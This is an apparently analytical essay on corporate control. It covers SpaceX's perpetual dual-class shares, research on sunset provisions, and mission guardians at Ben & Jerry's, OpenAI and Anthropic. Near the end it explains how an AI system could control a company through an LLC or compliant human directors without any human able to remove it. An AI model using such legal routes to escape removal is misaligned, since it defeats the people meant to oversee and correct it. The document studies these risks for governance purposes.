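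The argument for continuity is stronger. The company warns that its plans for the Moon and Mars may not make money for a long time, and that it may choose long-term projects over ones with quicker returns. Its AI business has lost money since it began and needs enormous spending. Stockholders with the power to replace the management might reasonably cancel such plans after two bad years, and some investors bought the shares because nobody had that power. The company also describes Musk's leadership and its engineering culture as critical to its success.

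But this is an argument for protecting Musk, and the charter also protects whoever gets his shares. If the company needs him in control because of his abilities, that control should end when he can no longer use them. A term converting the Class B shares on his death or incapacity would have kept all the continuity the prospectus describes. SpaceX's reasons therefore don't support leaving out an expiry term, though whether such terms improve companies in practice is a separate question.

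### Musk's own standard at Tesla

Musk has argued for a limit of this kind at Tesla. In early 2024 he posted that he wanted enough votes there to be influential, but "not so much that I can't be overturned", according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026) reports that he wanted about 25% of the votes so that he could push Tesla further into AI and robotics.

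With 25% of Tesla, Musk would have great influence, but the other stockholders could outvote him three to one if they agreed. SpaceX's other stockholders can't overturn him. SpaceX bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, so the limit he proposed for AI work at Tesla does not apply to the AI company he controls most firmly. He may have good reasons for treating the companies differently. Tesla was already public, with one vote per share, so it would have been harder to give himself super-voting shares there. But this explains how much control he could get at each company more than how much control anyone should have over powerful AI.

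The two standards may not stay separate. The Motley Fool describes Musk as pushing to merge the companies, and SpaceX can pay with its own stock without reducing his control much. Its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reduced his share of the votes by less than one percentage point. Based on the June share counts, even if SpaceX issued all the remaining Class A shares its charter authorises (nearly 29 billion) to other people, Musk would still have about 57% of the votes.

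Tesla's stockholders would have to approve a merger, and a high enough price might persuade them. If they were paid in Class A shares, they would give up their power to outvote Elon Musk along with their Tesla stock.

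## Does lasting control get worse with age, and do expiry rules help?

SpaceX's charter sets no end date for Elon Musk's special votes. Lucian Bebchuk, the Harvard law professor who commented on that charter, had argued against such arrangements nine years earlier in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, written with Kobi Kastiel. They accepted that a founder's control may benefit a company when it first sells shares to the public, but expected it to do less good and more harm as the company aged. They favour a sunset, a provision that ends special control rights on a set date or when a stated event occurs.

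### Why control might get worse

A founder who understood a market in 2005 may not understand it in 2025, and by then the original plan has probably succeeded or failed. Shares with extra votes keep the founder in charge anyway. Sumner Redstone controlled about 80% of the votes at the media companies CBS and Viacom in his nineties, when he reportedly could no longer speak coherently. *The Problem of Sunsets* (Fisch and Solomon, 2019) describes how his daughter Shari tried to exercise his voting power and the boards resisted. Both companies lost their chief executives in the fights that followed.

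Bebchuk and Kastiel also expect founders to sell stock while keeping control, which means bad decisions cost them less. A founder who wastes $10 million of the company's money loses $4 million if they own 40% of the stock, but only $500,000 if they own 5%.

The same arithmetic explains why founders don't give up their special votes once those votes do harm. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company and gets private benefits worth $50 million from control, and that ending the special votes would raise the company's value by $400 million. The founder would gain $40 million on their shares but lose the $50 million, so they refuse, and the other stockholders miss out on $360 million. In general, a founder with a fraction *x* of the equity and private benefits *B* gives up control only if the company's value would rise by more than *B*/*x*. That threshold is $500 million for this founder, and it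 would be $1 billion if they owned 5%.

In principle, the other stockholders could pay the founder the missing $10 million and still be much better off. But the founder can replace the directors who would negotiate the payment, and has a strong incentive to hold out for much more.

### The case for leaving founders in control

Goshen and Hamdani, in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), take a different view of what founders want. Many founders believe they can earn more than the market return with a plan that outsiders can't properly judge. If the company does badly, investors can't tell whether the founder is incompetent, unlucky or just not finished, so they may shut down a good project. The founder wants control to be able to finish it. If the plan works, all the stockholders share the profit in proportion to what they own.

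Their example is Henry Ford. The investors who controlled his first car company wanted to start selling at once, but Ford wanted to perfect the design, and they closed the company. Investors in his second company replaced him with Henry Leland. Ford insisted on controlling the third, the Ford Motor Company, which became one of the great successes of business history.

The story is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second company's investors did well without Ford. Leland renamed the company Cadillac and successfully produced the car that Ford had designed. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge this and say the example shows how much founders value control, not that founders are always right. When the Ford Motor Company went public in 1956, Ford's grandson gave it two classes of stock, which have kept the family in control ever since. This raises the same problem as the heirs' votes at SpaceX.

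Fisch and Solomon take no position on whether special votes are good for companies, but object to ending them on a fixed date. Companies choose dates from three to twenty years after listing, and the choices seem to follow no theory. The software company Workday chose twenty years when its two founders were 71 and 46. A fixed date can also give a founder who is about to lose control a reason to sell the company quickly, move good opportunities to another business or stop putting effort in.

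A common answer is to let the other stockholders vote on whether to extend the founder's rights. Fisch and Solomon doubt that they would vote fairly, because ending those rights gives them control, which is valuable in itself. They also ask why investors who could not judge the founder's plan at the listing should be able to judge it seven years later. This second objection is weak, because after seven years investors know whether the founder's earlier promises came true. Fisch and Solomon reply that the record is little help in judging the founder's next idea, but boards of ordinary companies have the same problem with every chief executive and still have to decide.

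Fisch and Solomon also point to Uber, whose investors pushed out its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, in 2017 despite his special votes. But they say they had heard that a loophole let one investor threaten to dilute Kalanick's control. Uber may therefore be an exception, and sunsets would hardly matter only if investor pressure always worked that way.

### What happens to older companies

The best-known comparison of companies with and without sunsets is a speech by Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner (Jackson 2018). According to IAS Plus' *SEC commissioner calls for curb on dual-class ‘forever’ shares* (2018), he and his staff examined 157 dual-class offerings from the previous 15 years and found that, seven or more years after listing, the companies without sunsets traded at a significant discount to the others. IR Impact's *SEC’s Jackson rejects permanent dual-class stock* (2018)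 reported that almost half of the companies gave insiders extra votes with no time limit.

This is weak evidence that expiry dates raise a company's value. Founders and their early investors decide whether to include one, and founders who accept it may run better companies. The year-seven result also depends on older listings, because companies that listed after early 2011 had not yet reached that age. According to Fisch and Solomon, the Council of Institutional Investors knew at the time of only three companies whose special votes had ended on a fixed date. Control expiring can therefore explain almost none of the gap, which must reflect investors' expectations or differences between the companies.

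Two larger studies compare dual-class companies with ordinary ones as both get older. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, started with 8,277 American companies that listed between 1980 and 2019, of which 695 had two classes of stock. They paired 563 of these with a single-class company in the same industry. Each match had listed within two years of its dual-class counterpart, had between half and twice its assets, and was similarly profitable. They measured value by Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets.

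At the end of their first year on the market, the dual-class companies had an average Q of 3.20, against 2.81 for the companies they were paired with, a premium of about 14%. The premium was gone after about five years, and a discount appeared between the seventh and ninth years. The long-run discount was about 0.2.

The same study tested whether insiders' shrinking stakes explain the decline. Insiders at dual-class companies owned 43.8% of the equity on average in the first year and 35.0% three or four years later. The gap between their share of the votes and their share of the equity grew from 14.7 percentage points to 22.7 by the eighth year. Where the gap had widened, Q fell by about 0.5 more than at single-class companies. Where it hadn't, the extra fall was about 0.2 and could have been chance. This suggests that a founder's falling stake is a better warning sign than the number of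 years since listing.

The results on founders' ages are harder to fit into Bebchuk and Kastiel's account. The early premium came mainly from companies whose founders were still in management and were 49 or younger at the listing. Those companies later lost more than three times as much value as those with older founders, although the younger founders were at most about 57 by then, too young to have declined much with age. Investors may instead have paid too much for promising young founders, or those founders' first idea may have become less valuable.

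Selection is the main weakness of this evidence, as Cremers and colleagues acknowledge. A company whose shares are in high demand can insist on special votes, and its value may fall later for reasons unrelated to those votes. Pairing companies by size and profit does not remove this difference in demand.

Kim and Michaely (2018) partly dealt with this problem in *Sticking Around Too Long*, using data on 900 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015. In one test, they paired dual-class companies with single-class companies that had the same Q at listing. The dual-class companies still lost more value as they aged, so a high starting price can't be the whole explanation. But founders may know better than investors how long their company's growth will last, and those who expect it to end soon have more reason to lock in control.

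In the full sample, dual-class companies less than 12 years past listing were worth 9% more than single-class ones. As they matured, their value fell by 10% more than that of single-class companies, which left the two about level. Profit margins and labour productivity also fell further at dual-class companies, and innovation slowed more.

Kim and Michaely also looked at companies where both classes of stock traded. Buyers paid 4.3% more on average for shares with more votes, and this premium was 3.3 percentage points higher at mature companies than at young ones. The two kinds of share usually have similar claims on profits, so the larger premium suggests that control had become more valuable to its holders. This fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument better than it fits the idea that investors simply lost enthusiasm.

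Both studies found that few companies give up special votes. Cremers and colleagues followed 695 companies, of which only 124 did so within nine years of listing, most often in the fourth to sixth years. Kim and Michaely found that 56 of 373 companies had given them up. The companies that converted gained value on average, but they chose when to convert, so we can't infer from their gains what a compulsory conversion would do.

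Some studies don't find the early premium. In *What's in a vote*, Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008) reported that dual-class companies traded at lower prices relative to fundamentals from the day of listing and for at least five years. The starting level seems to depend heavily on which companies a study compares. They also found that dual-class companies replaced their chief executives less often. This could be because special votes protect chief executives, or because founders who are good at the job stay in it.

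### Technology companies do better

Special votes have become more common among companies going public, though one might expect them to become rarer if they were generally bad for investors. In Ritter's count (*Initial Public Offerings*, 2026), 37 of the 90 operating companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. That is 41%, compared with 10% for the whole period since 1980. Among technology companies, it was 15 out of 31.

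Ritter also calculated investors' returns over the three years after listing and compared them with the returns on similar companies that had been public for at least five years.

| Offerings from 1980 to 2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
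| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

The difference is large for technology companies and small for the rest. Founder control hasn't stopped investors in new technology companies from doing well. But three years is too short to test Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument, since even Cremers and colleagues find no discount that early. Returns also differ from value, because an investor who pays a low price for a badly governed company can still earn a good return.

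CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) summarises research that links special votes for founders to the founders' bargaining power and to more valuable patents. Bargaining power did not predict special votes for controllers who weren't founders. If founders of the most promising companies can insist on control, those companies' good returns may come from their promise rather than from founder control. The same point weakens the case against special votes, because unusually promising companies also have more room to decline.

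The studies agree most closely that founder control is more likely to be worth having in a company's early years than in its later ones. They don't identify a year in which it should end, and in two of the three robustness tests by Cremers and colleagues, the discount appeared only from the ninth year.

### What should end the special votes?

Kim and Michaely found some kind of sunset at 66.2% of the dual-class companies they studied, but only 6.4% had one with a date. Nearly all the other sunsets took effect when insiders transferred their special shares or their combined stake fell below a set level. Kim and Michaely consider those triggers ineffective because the controller can avoid them by not selling. Fisch and Solomon see this as an advantage, since a founder who keeps a large stake also bears more of the cost of bad decisions.

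Which of them is right depends on the danger. A stake trigger is a sensible protection against a founder who has sold their shares, and the finding about widening gaps supports it, but it does nothing about a founder who still owns 30% of the company and has run out of ideas.

The level of the stake trigger matters too. According to a study by Andrew Winden that Fisch and Solomon cite, just over half of the companies with a stake trigger set it at 10%. A sole holder of ten-vote shares loses a voting majority at about 9.1% of the equity anyway, so a 10% trigger removes very little control. It matters far more when each special share carries 70 votes, as Mark Pincus's did at the games company Zynga. He could in principle have kept a majority with 1.4% of the equity. The review site Yelp had both a 10% trigger and a seven-year limit, and the trigger ended its special votes in September 2016,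 more than two years before the time limit would have.

Fisch and Solomon call it common sense to end a founder's extra voting rights when the founder gives them away or leaves them to heirs, because that founder's vision was the reason for the rights. Facebook's and Snap's charters allowed transfers to heirs, as SpaceX's does.

A departure trigger ends the founder's extra votes when the founder stops running the company. Pincus converted his shares voluntarily after he stepped down as Zynga's chief executive. A compulsory version covers founders who leave because of illness or a quarrel, but it also gives a failing founder another reason to stay in the job.

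Winden found a sunset triggered by death or departure at only 48 of 139 companies. Terms covering incapacity can also be narrow. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, a founder counts as disabled only if a doctor determines that they can't do any substantial paid work because of a condition that is likely to last at least a year or to kill them within one. A founder too ill to run Lyft might still be able to do a simple office job, and would then keep the votes.

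A fixed expiry date is harder to avoid, but a founder whose special votes control both the board and the stockholder vote can often amend the charter to move it. The strength of a sunset therefore depends on the rule for changing it. *Extending dual class stock* explains that Delaware courts have reviewed such extensions for "entire fairness", which requires the controller to prove that the terms and the process were fair. Trade Desk avoided this test because its extension met the MFW conditions, which require approval by both an independent committee and a majority of the other stockholders. Delaware's newer statute often requires only one of those approvals, so extensions may now be easier to defend.

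The article considers both tests impractical and recommends that the original charter state the conditions for an extension. This is better for investors, who can read the conditions before they buy. The Council of Institutional Investors has proposed such a rule, under which special votes would lapse after seven years unless a majority of each class of stock, with one vote per share, agreed to another term of up to seven years. Kim and Michaely suggest letting ordinary holders make a similar decision every seven years. Regular votes would also reduce the risk of the sudden loss of control that worries Fisch and Solomon, because a founder who is doing well could expect to win.

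### Votes that only a living person can hold

American exchanges don't require sunsets, but some exchanges elsewhere make special votes depend on a living person. Hong Kong barred dual-class companies until 2018, and the Chinese company Alibaba listed in New York instead. The rules its exchange adopted that year give special votes only to individual directors of the company. The votes end when the director dies, leaves the board, becomes unable to serve or transfers the shares to someone else. A trust or private company may hold the shares for the director, but the votes still depend on the director.

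Under listing rules that the United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority introduced in July 2024, individuals such as founders and directors can keep special votes without a time limit, but institutions that invested before the listing can keep them for only ten years. The difference makes sense because an individual's control ends at death at the latest, while an institution's might never end.

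Neither rule depends on who actually makes the decisions. A human director in Hong Kong could hold the special shares and vote them as an AI system recommended, and the shares would keep their special votes for as long as the director stayed on the board. If a company run by an AI system held such shares in London as an early investor, the ten-year limit would apply to it.

Death and retirement change who is in control even where the charter doesn't mention them. The heirs may keep the votes, but a different person decides how to use them. A company or an AI system neither dies nor retires, so most of the usual triggers work badly or not at all:

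| What ends the special votes | If a company holds them | If an AI system decides how to vote them |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Works | Works |
| A falling stake | Works if the company sells or is diluted | Works only if the legal holder's stake falls |
| A transfer | Fails if someone buys the company instead of the shares, unless the charter covers this | Fails if the operator replaces the system and the legal holder stays the same |
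| Departure from office | Fails if the trigger names only an individual | Depends on when the human office-holder leaves |
| Death or incapacity | Never happens, though the company may be dissolved | Never happens, unless the charter defines a failure that counts |
| Losing a renewal vote | Works | Works if other people hold enough of the votes |

Anthropic already uses both kinds of holder. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the company's founder share lapses once too few founders remain, while the share held by its trust has no expiry date.

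Fisch and Solomon's preference for event triggers is reasonable for human founders, because a charter can describe changes in their stakes, jobs and health. It is much less convincing for a controller that need not sell, resign or die. A fixed date would still be arbitrary, but it would be certain to arrive, and a renewal vote could extend control if the date came too early.

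## Can the guardians of an AI company's mission be made unremovable?

Elon Musk's special shares protect his position as head of SpaceX. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have used similar devices to protect people who are supposed to restrain the company. These mission guardians can override investors to serve the company's stated mission, which in both cases is to make sure AI benefits humanity. Investors cannot remove OpenAI's guardians. Anthropic's original plan let a very large majority of stockholders remove its guardians, but the company gave its founders just over half the votes when it listed in November 2026. Some of the rules are also in a private agreement.

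Delaware's rule against directors for life applies only to directors, so a company can have its directors elected by a charity or trust whose members choose their own successors. The directors then face regular elections, but investors have no vote in them.

### Guardians who do too much

Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little. AI companies need huge sums from investors, their founders and business partners have a lot of leverage, and their employees own stock. A guardian who blocks a profitable product annoys all these people and gains nothing.

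Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, accept this but think guardians may also do too much. Directors of an ordinary company answer to stockholders, who can judge them by profits and the share price. Nobody can measure benefit to humanity that way, so a company can't reward guardians for achieving it. If investors can't dismiss the guardians either, little stops them from making a decision that both harms investors and sets back the guardians' own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They argue that this has happened at two of the three companies that have had such guardians.

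The group is small because its definition is narrow. It excludes the clothing company Patagonia and the engineering group Bosch, which are controlled by mission bodies but have no outside investors seeking a profit. It also excludes Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, where the controlling trust or foundation mostly wants what investors want. That leaves Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

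### The ice cream licence

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for progressive politics as well as ice cream. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, the two sides agreed that independent directors who chose their own successors would control its board. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the company's "social mission" and "brand integrity". Unilever kept control of financial and operational matters.

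For about twenty years, Unilever and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their disputes in private. Then, in July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel. Opponents of the decision boycotted both companies, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and the directors and Unilever ended up in court. Unilever's chief executive resigned. Fried and Reiter put the fall in Unilever's market value at billions of dollars, far more than Ben & Jerry's was ever worth.

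The directors also lost on the issue itself. The Israeli business had needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew its licence. In 2022, before the old licence ran out, Unilever gave the business everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The directors had called such sales inconsistent with the company's mission but could no longer stop them. Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025, so the directors can no longer obstruct it in this way.

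### Four days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its directors also chose their own successors. They controlled a subsidiary in which investors held equity. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, a move that would have left the investors with very little. Altman returned four days later, and all but one of the original directors left the board.

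Fried and Reiter consider this a second case of double trouble. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, and some of the employees reportedly most concerned about safety, including Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result.

This reading depends on why the directors acted, and Fried and Reiter write only that safety was apparently part of the reason. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. If the review is right, OpenAI's directors mishandled an ordinary dismissal, which can also happen at a company with no mission.

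The departures are weak evidence too. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 over similar concerns, three years before the fight over Altman, so some of the later departures might have happened without it.

### Two failures out of three

Two of the three companies had failures, but three companies are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. If every company with such guardians had the same chance of failing, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 9% to 99%. The companies also had very different amounts of time in which to fail. Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted more than twenty years before it broke down, while Anthropic's guardians have had the right to choose most of its board only since late 2024.

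Fried and Reiter write that they don't know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society, and that such guardians might work well at other companies, perhaps indefinitely. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The Ben & Jerry's agreement did not clearly divide power. A licence is an operational matter, but the directors saw this one as a question of social mission, so each side could believe that it had the final say. Unilever's investors also had other complaints. The company's £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business failed in January 2022, during the dispute.

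Neither board could make its decision last. Unilever could give the Israeli business new rights without the directors' agreement. OpenAI's investors could not dismiss the directors, but the employees could leave, and the directors gave way within days. So the guardians damaged their missions partly by starting conflicts they were too weak to win. That is a reason for guardians to be more careful about which conflicts they start, but it does not show that they had too much power. Neither case tests what guardians would do if nobody could overrule them in practice.

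OpenAI's employees had this power because the company could not replace them. A walkout would do less harm to a company that relied on AI systems for most of its work, so legal rules about removal would matter more there.

### OpenAI since October 2025

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and appoints and removes all its directors. Investors own most of the rest and have no say in who the directors are.

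Investors can't vote on the Foundation's directors, because those directors choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter therefore think the reorganisation did little to reduce the risk of a repeat of the 2023 crisis. The Foundation can veto major transactions, and the company's directors must ignore investors' interests when they make decisions about safety and security.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California provide the main outside check, because both states regulate the nonprofit. An attorney general can sue a charity's directors for misusing its assets but does not choose the directors. California's attorney general also signed a memorandum with OpenAI that preserves the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors. It also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee stop the release of an AI model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.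 California can therefore enforce these specific promises as well as general charity law.

The parties can presumably change those promises. Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. OpenAI's guardians are secure against a vote of investors, but less so against a deal between the company and the attorneys general who supervise it.

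The Foundation may also be reluctant to use its powers. Fried and Reiter found that all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board, and he attends meetings of the company's board only as a non-voting observer. This change is useful but small, because Altman or someone he designates still makes the initial decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to choose to intervene.

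### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but a trust takes the place of OpenAI's Foundation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes five classes of common stock, which separate votes from money almost completely:

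| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
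| T | The Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

Classes T and F have one share each. The Trust's share elects four of the seven directors and has no expiry date. The founders' share decides the other three seats and almost everything else put to a stockholder vote. As Lichtenberg points out, the filing warns buyers of Class A stock that their votes will usually not affect the result.

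The founders can keep this power while owning very little of the company. The share counts Lichtenberg reports imply that each of the seven founders owned about 1.4% of the equity at the time of the filing, or about 10% together. Each has promised to give away 80% of their stock. They can give away as much as 98% and still have a say over the founders' share of the vote, so the seven could control 50.1% of the general vote with about 0.2% of the equity. By comparison, Musk needs to own about 12% of SpaceX to keep a majority of its votes.

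But no single founder controls Anthropic's special share. A majority of the founders decides how it votes, and if they can't agree, its votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left, the other six split three to three, and 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal. Then 60% of the special share's votes also go in favour, so the public has effectively decided.

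Founders lose their say if they quit, die, sell too many shares or commit misconduct that counts as cause for removal. The founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining. A September draft of the filing counted "co-founders or their successors", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). If founders can pass their places to successors, the share could outlast all seven.

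The public would gain less than it might expect from the end of the founders' share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would then switch to staggered three-year terms. The Trust would still elect most of the directors. Unless Anthropic's charter makes an exception, the rule that directors on a staggered board can be removed only for cause could also make it harder for the Trust to dismiss the directors it elects.

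Even a right to elect the majority does not guarantee control. One of the Trust's four seats was empty from May 2026, when the director Jay Kreps resigned, until at least early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break ties on the board. If the Trust's three remaining directors had voted against the other three, Dario Amodei, a founder and the chief executive, would have decided the matter. The Trust had also announced its choice for its first seat in May 2024, eight months later than planned.

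The trustees' power over the business is indirect. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they think a model is too dangerous to release, they have to persuade or replace the directors they chose. Kevin Frazier, who runs a University of Texas programme on AI law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that even the board make such decisions.

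### Who can overrule the Trust?

Anthropic included a way to overrule the trustees from the start. Its outside lawyers called this a failsafe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A sufficiently large majority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power.

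AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives the voting thresholds from an early version of the charter. Changing the Trust's rights in the charter took 75% of the general vote until November 2025 and 85% after that. The rights could also be changed through three separate votes, which from November 2025 required 75% of the founders' voting stock, half of the earliest preferred investors' stock and 75% of the other preferred stock.

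But these votes alone could not change the charter, because 75% of the directors also had to agree. On the five-seat board planned at the time, that meant four directors, including at least two of the three whom the Trust would elect. The Trust could replace any of its directors who seemed likely to agree. The charter therefore protected the Trust much better than Anthropic's public description suggested.

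In October 2026, loops read the latest version and found nothing in it that would let other stockholders override the Trust. The company can convert the Trust's share into ordinary stock only if the Trust consents. loops inferred that any failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which governs the trustees and was not public.

The two accounts are compatible. If the trust agreement lets stockholders replace the trustees or dissolve the Trust, they can amend the charter without overriding the Trust's objection, for example by appointing new trustees who consent to the change. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter described a power of this kind, which they call a "kill switch". As they understood it, a large majority of stockholders could end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed.

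The listing changed who can use such a power. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking stockholders to approve the founders' share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

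The employees' Class E stock probably explains his conclusion. It carries votes on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". If the Trust's powers are among them, the founders can't change those powers without the employees' agreement, so Class E limits the founders as well as helping them. But the Trust's independence would then depend on people who work for the founders.

The failsafe once protected investors from the trustees, but public investors probably can no longer use it without the founders' support. Assuming it still takes 85% of the general vote, the 49.9% held by everyone except the founders is not enough. The founders would need another 34.9 points, which is about 70% of the Class A votes if everyone takes part and 87% of those cast if a fifth of the Class A shares aren't voted. This conclusion would not hold if the trust agreement counts shares instead of votes.

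The founders may also be able to remove the Trust's directors for cause, since every voting stockholder can take part in such a removal, as in *Rohe*. Their 50.1% might be enough, depending on how the charter words their voting rights. But they would have to show serious misconduct, and the Trust would presumably choose the replacement.

The filing shows that, ordinarily, the Trust chooses most directors and the founders decide most other votes. The trust agreement determines who can dismiss a trustee and for what reason. Anthropic's lawyers have said that it also lets the company and some groups of long-standing stockholders take action to enforce the Trust. AI Lab Watch worried that they could use this power to control the trustees. A separate voting agreement may also restrict which directors the Trust can choose. Both agreements were private in early October.

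The Trust may not be permanent, even though it has no expiry date. According to KSL, the filing covers what would happen if the Trust's share disappeared or passed to someone not bound by the mission. Whoever held the share would choose most of the directors, though the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules.

### Who should hold the failsafe?

A failsafe is the only way to correct trustees who become careless, corrupt or obsessed with the wrong thing, but it may also let the people they restrain remove them for doing their job. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's failsafe makes a disaster like Ben & Jerry's much less likely, but they concede that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

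Raising the required majority does not solve this. Suppose a company's guardians stop two product launches, one that would have caused a catastrophe and one that would have been harmless, and the company's shares fall 20% each time. Both decisions look the same to investors, who see the loss but not the catastrophe that was prevented. If 90% of the votes favour dismissing the guardians in each case, they lose their positions both times with an 85% threshold and keep them both times with a 95% threshold. A threshold can separate good guardians from bad ones only if voters can tell them apart and care about the difference.

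Some investors, such as a pension fund with a stake in the whole economy, could lose more from a catastrophe than they gain from one company's profits. But an investor who judges the guardians by the share price will want to dismiss them when their decisions lower it, whether or not those decisions are right, and has no reason to dismiss guardians who approve everything. Giving investors the power to dismiss guardians as a failsafe therefore corrects guardians who intervene too much, but not those who intervene too little, which is the failure most critics expect.

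One advantage of giving the power to founders and employees is that they know more than outside investors about what the company's models can do. Many of Anthropic's staff also presumably joined because they care about its mission. But the founders run the company, so the Trust most needs to be able to stop them. Employees may also have a financial interest, because they may own stock other than their Class E shares, which have no economic value. At OpenAI, about nine in ten employees sided with the chief executive against the board.

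A failsafe can also affect guardians even if no one uses it. Fried and Reiter expect Anthropic's failsafe to discourage its guardians from acting the way the directors of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI did. Fear of its use could also discourage them from stopping a dangerous release, and outsiders would see only that the Trust never objected to anything.

It would be safer to let a large majority replace the trustees but not abolish the Trust. A majority frustrated by the trustees' refusals could still pick more compliant ones, so someone independent of the founders and investors would need to choose the replacements. Whoever chose them would also be a guardian, and someone would need the power to remove that guardian.

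## Can an AI itself control a company with no human able to remove it?

Elon Musk, OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees are all people, so the law lets them hold shares and offices in their own names. American law does not let software do this. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) quotes a standard statement of agency law under which a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. An AI system can therefore control a company only if people or documents give effect to its decisions. In a corporation, some human can normally refuse to do so. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that a limited liability company (LLC) can avoid this constraint because its last human can leave.

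### A human in every seat

Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, not a company or a program. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many other states follow, has the same requirement. If a charter named an AI system as a director, it would have no seat and its votes would not count.

The section limits who can sit on a board, but not whose advice directors follow. Suppose a corporation's only director puts every question to an AI system and votes as it recommends. The votes still count, because a human cast them. Bayern observes that a robot can do a great deal in law if a passive person consents, or merely doesn't object.

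Directors must use their own judgment, and one who has stopped doing so could lose a lawsuit. But someone has to find out and sue, and stockholders have little reason to do that while the system's advice is making them money.

The AI system in this example controls the company but could lose that control at any time. The director can disobey it, and stockholders can elect someone who ignores it. A contract requiring directors to obey the system would probably fail under the rule Laster applied to Ken Moelis's vetoes. The legislature's 2024 exception to that rule covers only contracts with stockholders, and software cannot be a stockholder.

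A company run by software can be a controlling stockholder, however. Suppose an AI system makes all the decisions of an LLC, and the LLC owns most of the votes in a corporation. The LLC could elect human directors, replace any who voted against its instructions, and hold a veto contract like Ken Moelis's. Every director would satisfy section 141(b)'s requirement that directors be natural persons, but none of them could remove the AI system, because they have no authority over the LLC. Whether anyone could remove it would therefore depend on the rules for LLCs.

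Delaware does block a simpler loop, in which a corporation controls itself by voting its own shares. Those shares carry no vote, whether the corporation holds them directly or through another corporation it controls. Bayern points out in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that LLC statutes typically have no such ban.

### How the last member leaves

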